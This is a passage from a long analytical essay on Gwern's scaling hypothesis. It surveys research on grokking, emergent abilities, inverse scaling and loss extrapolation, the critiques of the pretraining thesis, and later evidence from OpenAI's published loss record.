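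Researchers have since looked inside models to see how they add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each raise the probability of certain answers, rather than a table or a proper algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer. Another finds the last digit with a kind of small lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. This generalises far beyond memorised sums, as Gwern expected. But he also wrote in the essay that the simplest sub-model that predicts enough sums "just is arithmetic", whereas training gave these models a patchwork that works most of the time.

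### Grokking

The closest match to Gwern's mechanism came from a very small network. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) trained it on half of all possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock, and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps, the network had memorised the training problems but failed on nearly all the others. They kept training it, although it was already answering the training problems correctly, and after about a million steps it solved the others almost perfectly as well.

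Gwern's newsletter of June 2021 listed the grokking result as a new "scaling effect". The essay says that after enough examples there may be a "phase transition" from memorising to real arithmetic. That sentence cites a paper from 2021, so at least part of it dates from about the time of the grokking result, and it would be unwise to credit Gwern with a prediction. Power and colleagues also scaled up the training time, not the network or the data. Their result supports the claim that networks memorise first and learn the rule later, but by itself it doesn't support the claim that larger networks get further.

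Two studies from 2023 explain much of what happens. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that had learned addition modulo 113. It turned each number into an angle and added by rotating around a circle. The network developed this method gradually, well before its test scores improved, and the scores jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

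In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues tested almost exactly the trade-off Gwern had described. Training usually includes a steady pressure towards smaller parameter values, so it eventually favours solutions that need only small values. They argued that memorising needs larger values as the dataset grows and that a general rule does not, so there should be a critical dataset size at which both need equally large values. They predicted, and then confirmed, that a network which had already learned the rule would go back to memorising if they continued its training on too little data. For small networks on toy problems, this part of Gwern's conjecture has held up very well.

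It is less clear whether language models do the same. Gwern (2024) points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the original experiment can't be reproduced with one, because someone would have to train the model until it made no errors on its entire training text, which would be impossibly expensive, and then continue training for far longer. In *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou looked for a milder version in a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen its text once. They report that it memorised different groups of data at different times and began to generalise from each only after a delay. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, then memorise less of each text and generalise more.

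In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, the blogger Goedecke reasonably objects to claims of this kind. A model probably needs to memorise some facts before it can generalise from them, so ordinary learning will tend to look like grokking. Larger models also memorise more text, as Gwern concedes, and GPT-3 could sometimes repeat whole pages after training on them once. A language model seems to learn general rules while retaining what it has memorised.

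### Abilities that appear suddenly

Gwern wrote that a problem hopeless at a small scale may "suddenly become straightforward" at a larger one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Arithmetic was one of its main examples. GPT-3 models' scores on a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute and then climbed steeply.

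Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score 3%, one at 70% will score 17%, and one at 90% will score 59%. The skill improves steadily, but a graph of the scores is flat and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic became smooth. More than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in a large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Scoring image networks in the same way made them seem to acquire emergent abilities too, though nobody had thought of them as having any.

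This is a strong reply to anyone who finds the jumps mysterious. It matters less to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong to them, so a model can still become useful abruptly. The reply also offers hope for forecasting, because improvement that is smooth under the right measure can be extrapolated. OpenAI did this in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where it predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

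Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved, even under continuous metrics. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either found the solution or missed it, with little in between, and the share of successful runs increased gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size would have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck.

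That last result may explain some of the surprises, because labs train one very large model at a time. It also fits the sub-model account, in which training either reaches the general rule or stops at a shortcut. But the experiments used small models, and nobody can afford to repeat them with dozens of copies of a frontier model.

### Tasks that get worse with size

If everything gets better as networks grow, there should be no tasks on which larger models do worse. In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for finding some. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Eleven submitted tasks won a prize, though none was judged good enough for the top prizes. In one winning task, the model must write a sentence that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" because they had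 learned the proverb better, and it overrode the instruction.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute most of the failures to four causes: memorised text that overrides the prompt, imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data, an easier task that resembles the real one, and correct but misleading examples in the prompt. The proverb example fits poorly with Gwern's mechanism, because memorised material influences the output more as the model grows.

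Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered in the largest model. This supports Gwern's view of the long run, but it also makes extrapolating from a few model sizes riskier, since a downward trend may reverse and presumably an upward one may too.

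Researchers have since studied a different kind of scale, the amount of reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. More reasoning usually helps, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which it hurts. In one, the model must say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and the question includes an irrelevant probability about the variety. Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant number as they were given more room to reason. OpenAI's models mostly ignored such distractions, but when a question resembled a famous problem, they tended to misapply that problem's solution. The tasks were constructed for the study, so the results don't show how often reasoning backfires in ordinary use.

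### Blessings that have not arrived

In May 2022, Gwern revisited some of these claims in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, predicting that the largest vision models would solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network get them wrong. The prediction relied on a theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but a smooth fit, whose output doesn't change sharply between neighbouring inputs, requires about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of the data.

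In Gwern's geometric explanation, a network separates cats from dogs with a boundary made of many straight pieces, while the true boundary is curved. Where a straight piece departs from the curve, a tiny change to an image can make the network misclassify it. Adding parameters gives the boundary more and shorter pieces, so it follows the curve more closely. By the estimates Gwern gives, image classifiers are at least 100 times too small for a smooth boundary, and a language model of GPT-3's class might need 100 trillion parameters.

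In a note added in 2025, Gwern describes the prediction as "not yet proven" and the line of research as abandoned, in part because labs had turned to smaller models. Gwern writes that adversarial examples seem to weaken as the parameter count rises, but not necessarily when labs divide their compute between parameters and data in the most efficient way. A possible explanation, based on the theorem, is that efficient training increases the data along with the parameters, so the required network size grows as fast as the network itself.

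Experiments on language models had similar results. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had been trained specifically to resist attacks, though they learned more from such training. One result hints that longer training might improve robustness where greater size has not. *Communications of the ACM* describes a team that looked for grokking in image networks by testing them on adversarial examples, because nobody had seen it with ordinary test images. The team found that robustness could appear long after ordinary accuracy had stopped improving.

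Other blessings are in a similar state. The 2020 essay suggested that at a large enough scale, plain fully connected networks might work without the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. In the 2025 notes, Gwern calls this still plausible but says such networks remain distinctly inferior. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release without losing what it knew, has support from scaling research, but according to the same notes it was not yet in practical use. Training on images with text has not made loss fall much faster with scale, and Gwern reports that training on robotics data has brought "zero transfer" to other tasks.

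The largest revision concerns the mechanism. In 2020 Gwern thought that an enormous and varied dataset would force a network to go beyond memorising. In the 2024 essay, which Gwern was still editing in June 2026, that abundance of data is part of the problem. Gwern now thinks current models have learned an efficient mixture of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts, which works well on familiar material but fails in ways that no equally capable person would. Gwern proposes training a network many times larger than any that exists on a small, carefully filtered dataset, with large parameter changes at each step to move it away from the memorised solution, but rates the idea as "unlikely" to be right.

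Goedecke thinks the idea is worth trying but lists some evidence against it. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train good language models on very little text, has run for four years without producing a leap in generalisation, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained on restricted data showed no big jump either. Goedecke expects Gwern to answer that those models were far too small to memorise enough of their data. That may be true, but Gwern could give the same answer about any failure short of the full experiment. The full experiment would cost billions of dollars and would look like a failure for weeks or months before it could succeed.

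## Why better text prediction was thought to lead to general intelligence

A language model is trained only to give a high probability to the token that comes next. In 2020 it was far from obvious why this should produce anything like general intelligence, however large the network. Gwern's answer, the pretraining thesis, was that a model can't predict text as well as people do without understanding what the text is about, so if its predictions keep improving, it must eventually understand the text.

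The thesis draws on information theory. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because it can store each character in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to that character. A book of a million characters takes up a megabyte at 8 bits per character, but only about 88 kilobytes if good prediction brings the average down to 0.7 bits. Since the late 1990s, theorists such as Matt Mahoney and Marcus Hutter had treated good compression and intelligence as closely connected, and some thought them equivalent. The idea is still current at OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data.

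### From letter frequencies to sentences

*The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the case by tracking a model's loss, in bits per character, through the stages of training. The numbers are rough estimates that Gwern based on watching small networks predict one character at a time, and they are labelled illustrative in a note. The middle column below converts each loss into the number of equally likely characters that would be just as hard to guess among.

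| Bits per character | Equivalent choices | What the model has learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | Nothing yet |
| About 5 | 32 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | 8 to 16 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| Under 3 | Fewer than 8 | Which words turn up near each other |
| About 2 | 4 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | Pronouns and genre; a few sentences can pass as human |
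| About 0.7 | 1.6 | Gwern's figure for people |

A model first learns letter frequencies, which is quick because every line of text contains evidence about them. Words take longer, since there are thousands of them and any one may be missing from a dozen samples. The model then learns associations. After "Jefferson", it should give some extra probability to a "W", and once the "W" appears, it should give nearly all the probability to "ashington". Small words begin to matter next. In a sentence about Jefferson being president after somebody, "after" limits which presidents are possible. Older programs that count short sequences of words fall behind at around this stage because, however much text they memorise, they can't keep track of an open bracket or quotation mark.

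Each stage takes more training than the one before and reduces the loss by less. Gwern sees this as a reason to keep training, though diminishing returns would normally be a reason to stop.

### The last fractions of a bit

Gwern's example is a 73-character sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that has not learned gender and picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on that choice, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence, although any human reader would notice the mistake at once. Subtler errors add far less to the loss. If a model fails to track that a character has died, and this makes one word in every 50,000 characters five bits harder to predict, fixing the fault would lower its loss by only 0.0001 bits per character.

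A model at 1.1 bits per character may write fluently and still lack most of the abilities that let a person reach 0.7. Gwern's list of what is missing includes cause and effect, common sense, logic, following instructions and working out what a dozen scheming dinner guests want from one another. The model has already learned spelling and grammar by then, so it can improve its predictions only by learning these. Gwern concludes that the last bits are the most valuable, and reports seeing the final small drops in loss substantially improve a model's writing.

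The essay also compares this with human decisions. Most of life consists of actions nearly everyone can do, such as picking up a mug or walking down stairs. People differ mainly in the rare decisions, and a single bad one can lead to prison or death. An average over all decisions would hardly show these differences.

This explains how a small change in an average can hide a large change in ability, but it doesn't show that every small change reflects one. A model can also improve by 0.01 bits per character by memorising more song lyrics or learning how the legal notices at the bottom of web pages usually continue, and the average doesn't distinguish between these kinds of improvement.

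### How well people predict text

The figure of 0.7 bits is important to the thesis because it marks the point at which a model is supposed to have caught up with people. Such estimates began with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who asked people to guess upcoming characters and in 1951 estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Gwern quotes a passage from a 2011 paper that compares Shannon's estimate with 1.46 bits for a program that only counted sequences of characters. The paper raises the question of whether a machine could learn grammar and the nature of the world from that small gap.

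GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, and a token is roughly four characters of English, so GPT-3 was at about 0.6 bits per character. On Gwern's scale, it had already passed human level. This is partly because web pages are more repetitive than the prose used in guessing experiments, but also because people are bad at predicting text. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan had people compete with language models at predicting the next token of web text, and found that people did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3.

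This rules out the simplest form of the thesis, that a model with a human's average loss has a human's understanding. Small models beat people on average because they are much better at the statistical parts of the task, which makes up for what they fail to understand. Gwern's essay also contains a stricter form that is not ruled out. Gwern asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted the next character as well as a person could "for every string", including dialogues, mathematics lessons and trick questions about ice cream. Such a model could do any job that consists of writing. But nobody can tell from an average loss whether a model meets this condition, and there is no human loss figure at which to expect it.

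### Gwern's doubts

Gwern gave the thesis its best-known statement but admitted in the same essay to never having found it convincing, calling it "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". To Gwern, it felt too much like a magic trick. Computer science has plenty of methods that would in theory solve everything but are useless in practice, such as AIXI, Hutter's design for an agent that would behave optimally with unlimited computing power. Text prediction might have been another.

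*The Scaling Hypothesis* lists several ways better text prediction could have failed to lead to general intelligence. The signal from logic and reasoning might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The networks might be far too small. The architecture might be unable to learn abstraction, in which case its loss would level off too early. Or a model might keep learning facts and surface patterns, lowering its loss a little each time, without ever starting to reason.

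GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. "But apparently, it would've worked fine," the essay continues, adding that even older network designs probably would have worked, though less efficiently. This claim goes further than the evidence did. GPT-3 showed that prediction error was still falling as models grew, and that new abilities had appeared as it fell. It didn't show that reducing the error further would lead to general intelligence.

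### The argument in four steps

The clearest account of what the enthusiasts needed to be true came from someone who disagreed with them. nostalgebraist wrote it in July 2021 and published it that November as an unfinished draft, with a warning that some of its claims no longer had the author's full support. It breaks the argument into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as people add compute and data. This takes no new ideas, except perhaps in hardware, so somebody will do it.
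2. Loss may fall all the way to the intrinsic entropy of text, meaning the randomness that remains once a model has captured every pattern, including the hardest ones.
3. A model that had captured every pattern would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Abilities grow fast enough, as loss falls, for the increases in scale that people can actually afford to make a difference.

The third step is the pretraining thesis, which nostalgebraist readily accepted. Some text is advanced mathematics, so a model that can't write a textbook on étale cohomology predicts that text less well than it could. A model might also do worse on a discussion among leading economists because it can't invent the argument that a particular economist would make next. There was little evidence either way on the second step, that loss would keep falling. Loss might stop falling once the remaining patterns were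 too hard for the networks, and nobody knew how hard that was. Still, nostalgebraist agreed that it could well keep falling.

nostalgebraist rejects the fourth step. Even if enough compute would eventually turn a language model into an AGI, it matters whether a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times as much compute or 10^100 times as much. In a variant of the second case, the abilities that people mean by AGI sit in the very last sliver of loss above the entropy of text. The difference might then be so small that researchers would need far larger test sets just to detect it.

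That variant uses Gwern's own premise. If the last bits of prediction require the deepest understanding, and each further bit takes more compute than the one before, then the most important abilities come last and take the most compute. The third step is therefore persuasive for the same reason that the fourth is doubtful. Gwern would have to reply that useful reasoning starts well before the end of the curve. In 2021 the main evidence for this was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, which nostalgebraist also disputed.

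### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who writes about AI safety and the brain, raised a different problem in his July 2020 LessWrong post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, which is about the kind of computation a network performs. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers. Byrnes argued that some kinds of information processing can be done in this form only with a huge loss of performance.

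He thought that human understanding might be one of them. On his account, the brain holds many small models of how things look and behave. It understands a situation by searching for a combination of them that would produce what the person is seeing or reading, and this search can go on for as long as the problem requires. A transformer can learn to imitate the results of many such searches, much as a chess player can recognise a good move without calculating. But imitation works best near familiar cases. Someone developing a new idea has to build on conclusions reached a few minutes earlier, and a transformer's fixed number of layers allows little of this.

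Byrnes could accept that perfect prediction requires general intelligence. He objects to the second step, or to the second and fourth together, because his argument implies that transformers would stop improving early or need impractical amounts of compute. The argument depends on a theory of the brain that neuroscientists have not settled. It also depends on a judgement about what deep networks can't do efficiently, and past judgements of this kind have often been wrong.

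A model can also get around the fixed number of layers by writing out its reasoning. It can then read its own earlier steps, so a long answer gives it thousands of passes through the network in sequence. Later models rely heavily on this. It weakens the conclusion that the architecture has to change, but it does not fully refute Byrnes, because those models needed further training to use written reasoning well, and his doubts were about what a plain text predictor would do by itself.

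### What the curve implies in numbers

Gwern tried to quantify the first and fourth steps. For the GPT-3 models, Brown and colleagues fitted the formula L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. If this formula continues to hold, it gives the following.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Loss in nats per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 3,640 | 1.73 |
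| 10× | 36,400 | 1.55 |
| 100× | 364,000 | 1.39 |
| 1,000× | 3.6 million | 1.24 |
| 2.2 million× | 8 billion | 0.86 |

The fourth row is Gwern's hypothetical GPT-4. The last row is a guess at human-level performance, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* reaches by assuming that GPT-3 made twice the error of a person. Gwern calls the extrapolation irresponsible and estimates that training a model to that level would cost roughly what invading Iraq cost the United States. In Gwern's projection, the largest training runs would reach that level in 2027 if their compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had before 2020. If people instead waited for training to get cheaper, with the price of a fixed level of performance halving every 16 months, a run would still cost about a billion dollars in 2038.

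The guess is even shakier than Gwern's warning suggests. Because the exponent is so small, lowering the estimated human loss by 10% multiplies the required compute by nine. The assumption that GPT-3 makes "twice the error" also mixes up perplexity and loss. The only usable comparison Gwern found was on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them, against 1 to 2 for people, a range that OpenAI had given without a source. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or the number of equally likely choices that would be as hard to guess among. Halving the perplexity lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, which would put human level at 1.04 nats, not 0.86. The formula then requires 42,000 times GPT-3's compute, about a fiftieth of Gwern's figure.

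### Bits, nats and the halving of loss

The essay's most quoted number has a similar problem, because it mixes bits with nats. The essay asks what another 30% reduction in loss would bring, given how much GPT-3 gained from a reduction of about 50%. In nats, the loss fell from 2.30 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3, or 25%. Even this figure is approximate, because OpenAI measured the two models on different text.

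The correction strengthens the enthusiasts' case in one respect. If a fall of 25% was enough to turn GPT-2 into GPT-3, the 28% fall predicted by the formula for a thousand times more compute is a slightly larger step. In Gwern's version, it looked like a much smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

A reader who believed that GPT-3 had halved the loss might expect a later model to halve it again with a similar increase in compute. By the formula, GPT-2's loss corresponds to about 10 petaflop/s-days, so the 25% fall took roughly 370 times as much compute, while halving the loss takes 1.9 million times as much. Loss therefore falls more slowly than the essay implied, but each unit of reduction corresponds to a larger gain in ability. These two effects cancel in forecasts that go directly from compute to ability, because GPT-3's compute and abilities are the same however loss is measured,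 so only forecasts that rely on loss have to change.

### Where the curve would stop

Gwern's formula sets no lower limit on loss, so it must fail at some point. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that two of their own laws would eventually conflict. If labs followed Kaplan's advice, training data would grow only as about the fourth root of compute, and under the law for data, loss would then fall only half as fast as the law for compute predicts. They estimated that the two laws would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute budget, and warned that this could be off by a factor of ten either way. For the 1.24 figure, Gwern allowed for a crossover but assumed that it would come after another two or three orders of magnitude.

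In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same trade-off and fitted this formula for the loss: L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3's size and data, it gives 2.00 nats. With a thousand times more compute, split in the best way between size and data, it gives 1.78. That is a fall of 11%, not 28%, and no budget would bring the loss down to 0.86, because the formula never goes below 1.69. DeepMind used its own text and tokens, so its 1.69 can't be compared directly with Gwern's 1.73, but the argument here depends on the shape of the curve.

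Whether this is bad news for scaling depends on which part of the loss matters. On DeepMind's formula, GPT-3 was 0.31 nats above the floor and the larger model is only 0.09 above it, so the extra compute removes about 70% of the loss that could still be removed. If the third step is right, that is an enormous gain, but it may not be if the important abilities lie in the last 0.09 nats. The floor is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from models that were all well above it. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, refitted DeepMind's data in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82, which differs from DeepMind's estimate by more than 0.09 nats.

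### Finnveden's extrapolation from benchmarks

Lukas Finnveden, a LessWrong user who works on AI forecasting, tried to avoid the human loss figure. In December 2020 he extended the trends in the GPT-3 models' benchmark scores and asked how much larger a model would have to be to reach the best possible performance. Benchmarks at least have human scores to compare with, and they test something closer to what people want from a model.

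In his summary, he estimates that if progress continued at its existing pace, a model trained with about 10^27 operations, some 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, might match the error rate of paid crowd workers on the benchmarks most like next-word prediction. If progress on those benchmarks slowed to the rate at which general text prediction was improving, reaching that error rate on LAMBADA, one of the benchmarks, would take about 10^30 operations, or 3 million times GPT-3's compute.

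The second figure is close to Gwern's, and Finnveden explained why. Gwern had taken the gap between GPT-3 and humans on LAMBADA and assumed it would close at the slower rate of improvement on ordinary web text. By Gwern's own numbers, loss on LAMBADA fell 49% between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from 2.15 to 1.10 nats (a perplexity of 8.6 to 3.0), while loss on web text fell 25%. Finnveden also objected that Gwern had left out the expected slowdown after the crossover and had no source for human performance. Finnveden is clearly right about the mismatched rates and the missing source, and including the slowdown would raise the estimate.

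The thousandfold difference between the slow and fast cases is large, but much narrower than nostalgebraist's range of one order of magnitude to a hundred. Finnveden also noted that his best guess for the size of a near-optimal model was close to the median in Ajeya Cotra's AGI forecast, which was based on comparisons with the brain. He counted this as some evidence that the median was about right. But his evidence is about benchmarks, and a model can match crowd workers at filling in the last word of a paragraph long before it can replace them at other tasks.

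### Training runs since

Labs have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use, so any comparison with these forecasts relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, some 65 times as many as GPT-3. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26, or 1,600 times as many as GPT-3, and includes a good deal of reinforcement learning. The compute of the largest runs therefore doubled about every six months. Gwern had expected the faster trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, to break.

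The largest runs had thus roughly reached the fourth row of the table by the middle of the decade. Data centres planned for 2028 to 2030 might allow pretraining runs 900 times the size of GPT-4's. Those would still be nearly 40 times too small for the last row, at 7 × 10^29 operations, but they would exceed the 42,000-fold increase that follows from reading "twice the error" as perplexity. Better training methods also let labs reach a given loss with less compute, so these multiples overstate how much more compute is needed.

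### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models over four years, data that would have been useful to everyone in this argument. A base model has been pretrained on text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, later models have gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.7.

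Log-perplexity is another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it uses the natural logarithm, so the figures are in nats. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, which is more predictable than web pages, and nobody has reported how well people predict that code, so comparing 0.76 with Gwern's 0.86 doesn't show that models have passed human level. The record is useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another. It can't show whether loss still follows the 2020 curve, because it lacks the training compute for each model, an omission Raschka regrets.

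It does show that loss is still falling, and lately much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.07, from 0.76 into the middle of OpenAI's window, would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The power law does not predict this acceleration. If compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by a constant percentage, so the yearly drops should slowly shrink.

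The bend may be due more to OpenAI than to scaling. On LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the March 2026 model Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used compute it previously could not. That would produce a slow line followed by a steep one even if the underlying pace of progress had not changed. This explanation fits the timing well and implies that the steep part will end when OpenAI has caught up.

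Some people also question the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the chart might not correct for a vocabulary change after GPT-4. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to guess, so an uncorrected chart would hide some of the progress made when OpenAI switched. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text.

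### Whether lower loss brought the abilities

Loss is still falling six years after GPT-3, which is very strong evidence for the first of nostalgebraist's steps. The record also bears on the fourth step, which mattered most. Loss fell by 16% between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce important mathematics, less than it fell between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If the lower loss was responsible, then useful abilities did not depend on a last small reduction in loss that models could not reach, and nostalgebraist was wrong about the fourth step.

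But OpenAI changed other things at the same time. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved a great deal through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

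Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much models improve without getting better at predicting text. He measured how well the base models of 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026, predicted text newer than any of them. Then he fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. The fit was close (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of the improvement, with a margin from 35% to 75%, would have happened without better text prediction. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which eases one of the worries about OpenAI's chart.

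The other half was associated with lower loss, which supports a weaker version of the fourth step. Better prediction did go with more general ability, at prices that companies were willing to pay. But the sample is only 19 models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. A base model with lower loss may also improve more from reinforcement learning, in which case the two halves aren't independent.

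None of this has made abilities easier to predict from the curve. When OpenAI's chart came out, Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

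## The dispute over what GPT-3 had shown

In May 2020 nobody could say which abilities GPT-3's lower loss should have brought, so people could only judge the ones it turned out to have. nostalgebraist did this within days, in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, and was not impressed. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance because it showed how much people could gain just by enlarging a transformer, when few people knew this. By 2020 the whole field knew, and other labs had already built transformers with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, any of which could equally have been called GPT-3.

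nostalgebraist liked GPT-2 a great deal and had no quarrel with the new model as such. His complaint was that OpenAI had spent its paper on benchmarks, the standard tests that language-processing researchers use to compare systems, and had neglected more interesting results. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a passable sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". Earlier language programs had struggled with invented words, and the critic Gary Marcus had made much of this. OpenAI tried the test six times, reported six successes and left it there, without a larger sample or a comparison across model sizes.

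Some time after November 2021, nostalgebraist reviewed his post and withdrew part of it. He called his objection to the name inane. He had also called the paper about the least interesting one on transformers imaginable in 2020. He now thought this was wrong even as hyperbole, because it is worth knowing what happens at such a scale even if nothing new happens. But he still endorsed most of his criticisms, especially those of few-shot learning.

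### What the examples in a prompt do

Brown and colleagues called few-shot learning a form of "meta-learning". They explain in a footnote that the term applies whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch while reading the prompt or just recognises one from its training, though it sounds as if it means only the first.

If GPT-3 were learning from examples, its performance should keep rising as people add more. nostalgebraist found only two graphs that tested this. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, the score rose with the first example and was fairly flat after that. In the other graph, the task was to remove random symbols from the middle of a word, and larger models improved faster as the number of examples grew. nostalgebraist granted that this was more impressive, but thought it showed little about understanding language.

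His best argument concerned OpenAI's arithmetic tests, which put fifty solved problems into the prompt before the one GPT-3 had to answer. If the model had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it would hardly need examples to interpret a plus sign. If it could instead work out the rules of any formal system from examples, the examples would matter, but this would be a kind of general intelligence, and OpenAI would surely have made more of it. He argued that neither explanation required fifty examples and asked, "What information is conveyed by example #50 that wasn't already known by example #49?"

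One commenter thought GPT-3 did have the general ability and called it the first "proto-AGI". nostalgebraist proposed testing this with fake arithmetic, in which the symbols have non-standard meanings. A general reasoner should do about as well on this as on real arithmetic, and should find a system hard because its rules are complicated, not because they are unfamiliar. The user dxu replied that many people would fail such a test too, which is why similar puzzles appear in IQ tests. Failure therefore wouldn't prove that a model can't reason, but success would have been informative, and OpenAI had not tested for it.

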